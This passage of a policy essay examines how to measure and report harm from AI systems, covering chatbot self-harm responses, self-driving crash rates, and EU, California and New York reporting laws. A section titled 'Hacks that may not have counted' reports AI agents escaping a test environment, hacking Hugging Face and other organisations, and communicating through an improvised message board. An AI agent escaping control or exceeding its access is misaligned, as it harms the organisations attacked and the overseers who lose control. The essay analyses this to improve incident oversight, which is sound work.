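| Harm per use is falling | Mitigating | Receding |

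If the evidence is too weak to determine either trend, they call the result "unclassifiable". They gave this label to cyberattacks on large financial companies. Recorded data breaches at these companies fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while those in the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Nobody knew how many attacks had been attempted. They also called deepfake scams unclassifiable, a more cautious verdict than Abraham and colleagues reached on deepfakes.

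Comparing two periods cancels out a constant reporting bias. If the press reports 2% of cases in both years, the trend is correct, but if it reports 2% and then 4%, a stable harm appears to double. Yearly comparisons also miss a sharp rise and fall within one year.

The paper's main example is chatbots and self-harm in the United States. The paper estimates that people seeking support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm had 4 million conversations with chatbots in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The chatbots responded badly in 2.4 million of the 2024 conversations and 4 million of the 2025 ones, so the share of bad responses fell from 60% to 33%. The paper classifies this as "mitigating", with a probability of 59%.

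That conclusion depends almost entirely on data from OpenAI. The researchers applied the company's figure for weekly users with signs of suicidal planning or intent, 0.15%, to both years and to every company's chatbots. The share of bad responses came from OpenAI's tests of its own models on especially difficult conversations. The fall from 60% to 33% therefore mostly reflects OpenAI's claim that its newer models respond better, and is not independent evidence that users were safer.

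### What a mile measures that a chat doesn't

Mengesha and colleagues' result for self-driving cars is much more convincing. Companies reported 537 crashes to the federal road safety agency in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, while the estimated distance driven rose from 57 million miles to 187 million. The crash rate therefore fell from 9.4 to about 5.5 per million miles.

The 2025 mileage is an estimate. The researchers scaled up Waymo's announced mileage using its share of the industry's miles driven (49%) and reported crashes (68%). Using either figure alone would give a rate of about 4.4 or 7.5. Both are below the 2024 rate, so the conclusion still holds.

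Miles are a good measure of exposure to risk because a car can crash on any of them and records its distance automatically. A mile on a busy street is more dangerous than one on an empty motorway, but miles are roughly comparable between two versions of the software driven on similar roads.

Chats vary in length and subject, from one question about a recipe to a thousand messages about suicide, so a rate of harm per chat can mislead. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million chats a month, a million of them about medicines, and gives 1,000 harmful answers about medicines. That is ten harmful answers per million chats. If people then start having another 100 million chats a month, all about writing emails, the rate falls to five per million, although the chatbot's medical advice is as dangerous as before. The number of medicine questions would be a better denominator.

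Dividing by the number of programs is no better, because it ignores how much people use them. Suppose two generators each write 1,000 reminder programs, and ten owners in each group take a double dose. Both generators have a rate of 1% per program. But if people use the first generator's programs for an average of three days and the second's for 300, the first causes 100 times as many double doses per day of use.

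For a fault like the one in Ruth's program, the closest equivalent to a mile might be a restart of the phone after its owner has confirmed a dose. An AI company can count the reminder programs its model has written, but it can't count the restarts unless those programs send back records.

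## Who must report harm from an AI system, and what should a report contain?

California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report how far the cars have travelled. But the EU, California and New York do not require AI companies to report how many programs or conversations their models have produced, or how many tasks they have carried out. Their reporting rules for AI mostly cover single severe events, and some have yet to take practical effect.

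### Four duties and their start dates

| Law | Applies from | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | August 2, 2026, but see below | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
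| EU AI Act, Article 55 | August 2, 2025 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" |
| California, SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Developers of frontier models | Essentially the same as in California | 72 hours |

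*High-risk* systems under the EU law include software that ranks job applicants or forms part of a medical device. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that a July 2026 change to the law left Article 73 applying without the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Those rules don't apply until December 2, 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and August 2, 2028 for products such as medical devices. Until then, Article 73 probably has little practical effect.

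The European Commission was supposed to publish guidance on Article 73 by August 2025. It released a draft and a report form that September, took comments until November 7, and has apparently not issued a final version. The draft leaves general-purpose models to Article 55, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025). The Commission published a separate form for those models on November 4, 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). A voluntary EU code of practice replaces "undue delay" with deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

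California's definition is much narrower than the EU's. A *critical safety incident* has to be one of four things:

- death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour
- death or injury after the developer loses control of a model
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
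- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely

New York uses the same definition of catastrophic risk as California, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Both states also let members of the public report incidents.

None of these laws requires regulators to publish individual reports. California exempts these reports from its public records law, and from 2027 its Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised annual summary. EU authorities must keep companies' information confidential. When the EU's AI Office finds that a company under its supervision has broken the rules for AI systems, the Office must publish the decision and the company's name.

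### Hacks that may not have counted

The first test of these definitions came when AI agents broke into other organisations' computers. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), OpenAI told the AI Office about the hack, and the Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation.

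Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) describes two other incidents that OpenAI did not formally report. In one, its agents used a German-language website as an improvised message board. In the other, according to independent researchers, the agents targeted RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said it could not confirm the attempted exploit.

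Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report even the Hugging Face hack. Fischer and Presta point out that the hack arguably falls outside the Act's definition of a serious incident, since it killed or injured nobody, disrupted no critical infrastructure, infringed no fundamental rights and did no serious harm to property. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but this guidance isn't binding. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the hack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) also raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing, because it generally excludes testing before a product goes on the market.

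In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). A regulator with a complete set of reports would already know how many incidents had happened.

California's AI safety law, SB 53, did not cover the Hugging Face hack, according to Pho (2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had opposed the law but asked the state to strengthen it after the hack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

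Where no reporting duty clearly applies, companies decide when to disclose an incident. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell Australia's government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to disclose that Gemini had hacked three companies, and did so only when a newspaper asked for comment.

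### A clinic's leak and a chatbot's bad habit

At least these hacks had identifiable victims and a clear beginning. Consider two quieter cases.

In the first case, the manager of a small clinic asks an AI tool to write a booking program. The program saves 3,000 patients' records at a public web address, where a stranger finds them. In the second, a chatbot answers 10 million questions a month about missed tablets. Once in every 20,000 answers, it tells someone to take two tablets next time, which makes 500 bad answers a month. Suppose 20 of the people who get those answers end up in hospital, in 15 different countries.

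| Duty | The clinic's leak | The chatbot's advice |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 | No | Probably not |
| EU, Article 55 | Arguable | Arguable for each serious injury, but not for the pattern as such |
| California | No | No |
| New York, from January | No | No |

The clinic's program may not be an AI system under EU law. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs, and a booking program with fixed rules does not do that, even if an AI wrote it. The tool that wrote the program is an AI system, but writing booking software is not a high-risk use. The leak could still be a serious incident under Article 55 if the model "indirectly" led to a breach of privacy law. According to A&O Shearman, the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 would make breaches of fundamental rights reportable only if they are significant and large-scale. If the AI Office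 read Article 55 the same way, a leak of one clinic's records would probably not be reportable.

Privacy law requires the clinic to report the leak. In the EU, it must normally tell the data protection authority within 72 hours. In the United States, it must tell the patients and the federal health department, which publishes leaks that affect 500 or more people. But neither report has to identify the model that wrote the program. If the same coding error by one model caused leaks at 40 clinics in 12 countries, each country's authority would receive three or four reports about apparently unrelated mistakes. The tool's developer, like many compounding pharmacies, might have no duty to report anything.

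The chatbot's developer might have to report each hospital stay to the AI Office if it learned of the patient and saw a likely link to the advice, but it would usually not learn of the patient. The developer could find the 500 bad answers more easily because it holds the conversations, but a bad answer that injures nobody is not a serious incident. In California, even 600 hospital stays might not qualify as a catastrophe, because the law requires the harm to come from a single incident and each patient would have had a separate conversation.

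A duty to report patterns would need a different trigger, such as a doubling in the rate of a specified type of bad answer. The company would have to report the change within, say, 15 days of detecting it, whether or not it knew of anyone who was injured. A company that didn't look for the pattern would have nothing to report, so the law would also have to specify what companies must measure.

### What medical regulators want to know about generative devices

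Device makers have broader duties and must report even a single serious injury. In the United States, they generally have 30 days to tell the FDA. But the FDA doesn't usually apply its device rules to apps that only remind people to take their medicine, so nobody would have had to report Ruth's fall.

The FDA's latest position on generative devices is still the discussion paper it took comments on until October. None of the options in that paper binds manufacturers.

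Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has explored the problem through AI Airlock, a programme in which it works through regulatory difficulties with companies that make AI devices. At an MHRA workshop on February 11, 2026, regulators, clinicians, academics and developers discussed planned updates and monitoring after sale. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop* records the participants' views and is not official policy.

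They considered three products: a language model that summarises patients' notes for doctors, a tool that assesses skin lesions in pharmacies and another that helps identify inherited eye diseases. Much of the discussion concerned *predetermined change control plans*, in which a manufacturer sets out in advance which changes it may make to a device, within what limits, and how it will check them. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a full new assessment. Such a plan resembles the design envelope for a skull plate. British law does not yet formally provide for these plans.

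The participants tried out a draft MHRA flowchart for deciding whether a change is "significant" and so needs a new assessment. The user checks whether the device's purpose has changed, then what has changed in the product or model, and finally what effect this could have. The participants thought technical details alone could not determine whether a change was significant. Moving a decimal point on a screen is a tiny code change, but it might lead a doctor to misread a dose.

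Small changes can also add up. Suppose each of ten updates makes the summarising tool 5% more likely to leave out an allergy. No single update looks alarming, but together they raise the omission rate by 63%. The participants agreed that manufacturers and regulators should consider cumulative change, but did not decide when it should trigger a new assessment.

They also felt that a manufacturer shouldn't be able to make a change under a plan if it can't adequately monitor that change. The rule is sensible, but nobody has defined the minimum monitoring it would require. A device maker that builds on another company's model may not even know when the model has changed. The MHRA's report recommends robust monitoring before and after each change, so that the manufacturer has a baseline. For the eye-disease tool, that baseline would take a long time to collect because so few people have the diseases.

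### Is more reporting worth the trouble?

*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest case for a general reporting system. It argues that tests before release can't reveal every risk of a general-purpose model, and that companies know far more than regulators about what happens afterwards. Reports would give governments evidence before they decide on stricter rules. This could appeal to both supporters and opponents of such rules, because a regulator that knows which harms are real is less likely to restrict harmless uses.

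Gailmard and colleagues divide the design of a reporting system into six decisions: which events to report, what information to include, who reports, when, who sees the reports, and which penalties and protections apply. They recommend compulsory reports for a narrow set of severe events and voluntary reports for lesser harms. They warn that if the compulsory part is too broad or vague, companies may comply only superficially or overwhelm the regulator with poor reports.

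The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which an expert group wrote for the state's governor in 2025, also supports adverse-event reporting. It favours combining compulsory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users.

This division is a reasonable start, but reporting would be voluntary for most harms from unique artifacts. The clinic's leak and each piece of the chatbot's bad advice are too small to count as severe events. The system would then depend on reports from users who often don't know that an AI caused their problem.

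The Paragon Health Institute, an American think tank, would require surveillance only for products that combine unpredictable output with serious risk. A chatbot that advises people on insulin would clearly qualify. It is less clear whether Ruth's program would. Its generator is unpredictable, since the same request can produce a sound program or a faulty one, but the finished program behaves the same way every time. The risk from a reminder also doesn't look serious until someone takes a second tablet by mistake. Under Paragon's test, many harmless products would avoid the cost of monitoring, but someone would have to recognise the dangerous ones in advance.

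One fair objection to reporting is its cost. If one in 100,000 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users sent a report each week, there would be 12,000 reports to handle. At 15 minutes each, that would take 3,000 hours a week, or 75 full-time staff. At $130,000 per person, the staff would cost about $10 million a year. Gailmard and colleagues give the same figure for the entire 2024 budget of the US government's AI Safety Institute, which later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

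On the other hand, the FDA's drug database has received almost 18,000 reports a week on average since 2004, not counting duplicates. Software can sort reports and group similar ones, so people would not have to spend 15 minutes on each. A large number of reports is less of a problem than reports that lack the facts needed to group them, such as "The chatbot gave me bad advice."

Confidentiality is harder to resolve. Companies worry that a report could reveal the instructions they give their models, count as an admission of fault or show attackers where a system is weak. The Commission has tried to ease the second concern by saying that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Keeping reports confidential may encourage companies to report more, but it prevents outside researchers from combining reports on several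 companies' products. A regulator could keep the full reports private and publish a table of counts by generator, type of fault and severity.

These aims can conflict. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) observes that published proposals have different or even conflicting goals and design choices. A system meant to punish negligence needs names and proof, while one meant to spot new kinds of harm needs many reports, including uncertain ones. People are less likely to send uncertain reports if they fear punishment.

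### A minimum report

New York's law requires a report to give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model (IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*). California requires the same details. These are enough to alert an official to an emergency, but not to pool reports or investigate a case. The EU's form for general-purpose models is better. It follows the code of practice, which calls for the model involved, the chain of events, the causes and any related patterns the company has found.

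The methods described so far require at least seven things:

| Field | What fails without it | Who has it | Privacy problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator: model version, instructions and tools | Counting by generator; comparing versions | The AI company and the app's developer | Instructions may include facts the model remembers about the user |
| Copy of the artifact | Confirming the fault; scanning other programs for it | The user, and sometimes the company | A program or chat may contain health details or passwords |
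| Inputs and logs | Re-running the case; finding out what an agent did | The AI company, often for a limited time; shops and other services | They may include private messages, some from other people |
| Outcome | Working out whether the output led to the harm; comparing its frequency with what is expected | The user, relatives or a doctor | Medical or financial details |
| Severity | Deciding which reports to read first | A doctor, or whoever dealt with the damage | A rare injury can identify someone |
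| Times of the request, the failure and the harm | Checking that the cause came first; weekly monitoring; spotting a shared trigger | The user's device, the company and the hospital | Exact times could link a report to a hospital record |
| Exposure | Calculating a rate; comparing generators | The AI company, though not always | Counts for very small groups may reveal who is in them |

No single person has all of this information. Ruth knows when she fell and that the alarm rang twice, but she doesn't know which model version wrote her program. The company does, but it doesn't know that she fell. A practical system would therefore split the report between them. Ruth or her doctor would fill in the outcome, severity and approximate times, and attach the program if possible. The company would identify the generator and add the inputs and logs.

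The company needs a way to match Ruth's report to its own records. An AI model could write a reference number into every program it produces and show one at the end of each conversation or task, like the batch number on a box of medicine. Ruth would copy the number into her report, and the company would use it to find the right records. This would fail if she had asked a different AI to rewrite the program and the number had disappeared. It also wouldn't work for a model that runs on the user's own computer, because no company would hold the records.

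The company should preserve its records as soon as the first half of a report arrives, even if nobody has yet decided whether the report is important. Any reporting system could copy two rules from Article 73. A provider may send an incomplete report first and finish it later. Before telling the authorities, it must not investigate in a way that alters the AI system and so might affect later inquiries into the cause.

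Ruth should also be able to choose what the company sends. The regulator might need only her request for the reminder program, not the 40 other conversations in which she discussed her family. Consent is harder when a daughter reports that a chatbot encouraged her father's delusions. She can describe what happened, but he may refuse to release the chats. The regulator could still count her report with others about the same generator and mark it as unsuitable for investigating the individual case.

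Trade secrets are easier to protect than private conversations. A developer could submit a *hash* of its app's system prompt, a short code calculated from the text, instead of the prompt itself. Two reports with the same hash almost certainly involve the same instructions, so investigators can pool them without reading the prompt. But changing one comma produces a different hash. A developer that edits its prompt every day would appear to have hundreds of unrelated generators, so it would also have to say which versions differ only slightly. If the reports pointed to a problem, the regulator would need the right to see the prompt.

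The company can supply exposure figures once a month for everyone, so they don't belong in individual reports. Suppose two generators each have 12 reports of double doses after a restart. If the first generator's programs restarted 50,000 times and the second's restarted 5 million times, the rates are 240 and 2.4 per million restarts. Without the exposure figures, the two generators look equally dangerous. If the programs send no data back, the company could still report how many reminder programs its model wrote each month, and a survey of owners could estimate how many are still in use.

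Companies have an incentive to choose a denominator that makes harm look rare, such as all conversations when only those about medicines matter. According to an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, the most demanding duties in the AI Act already rest on what companies declare about themselves. The letter calls for the EU to build the capacity to check. Exposure would be one of the easier things to audit. An auditor could draw a random sample of a month's conversations on the company's own computers, have software label their subjects, and see whether the totals agree with the company's. People would read only enough of the conversations to check the labels.
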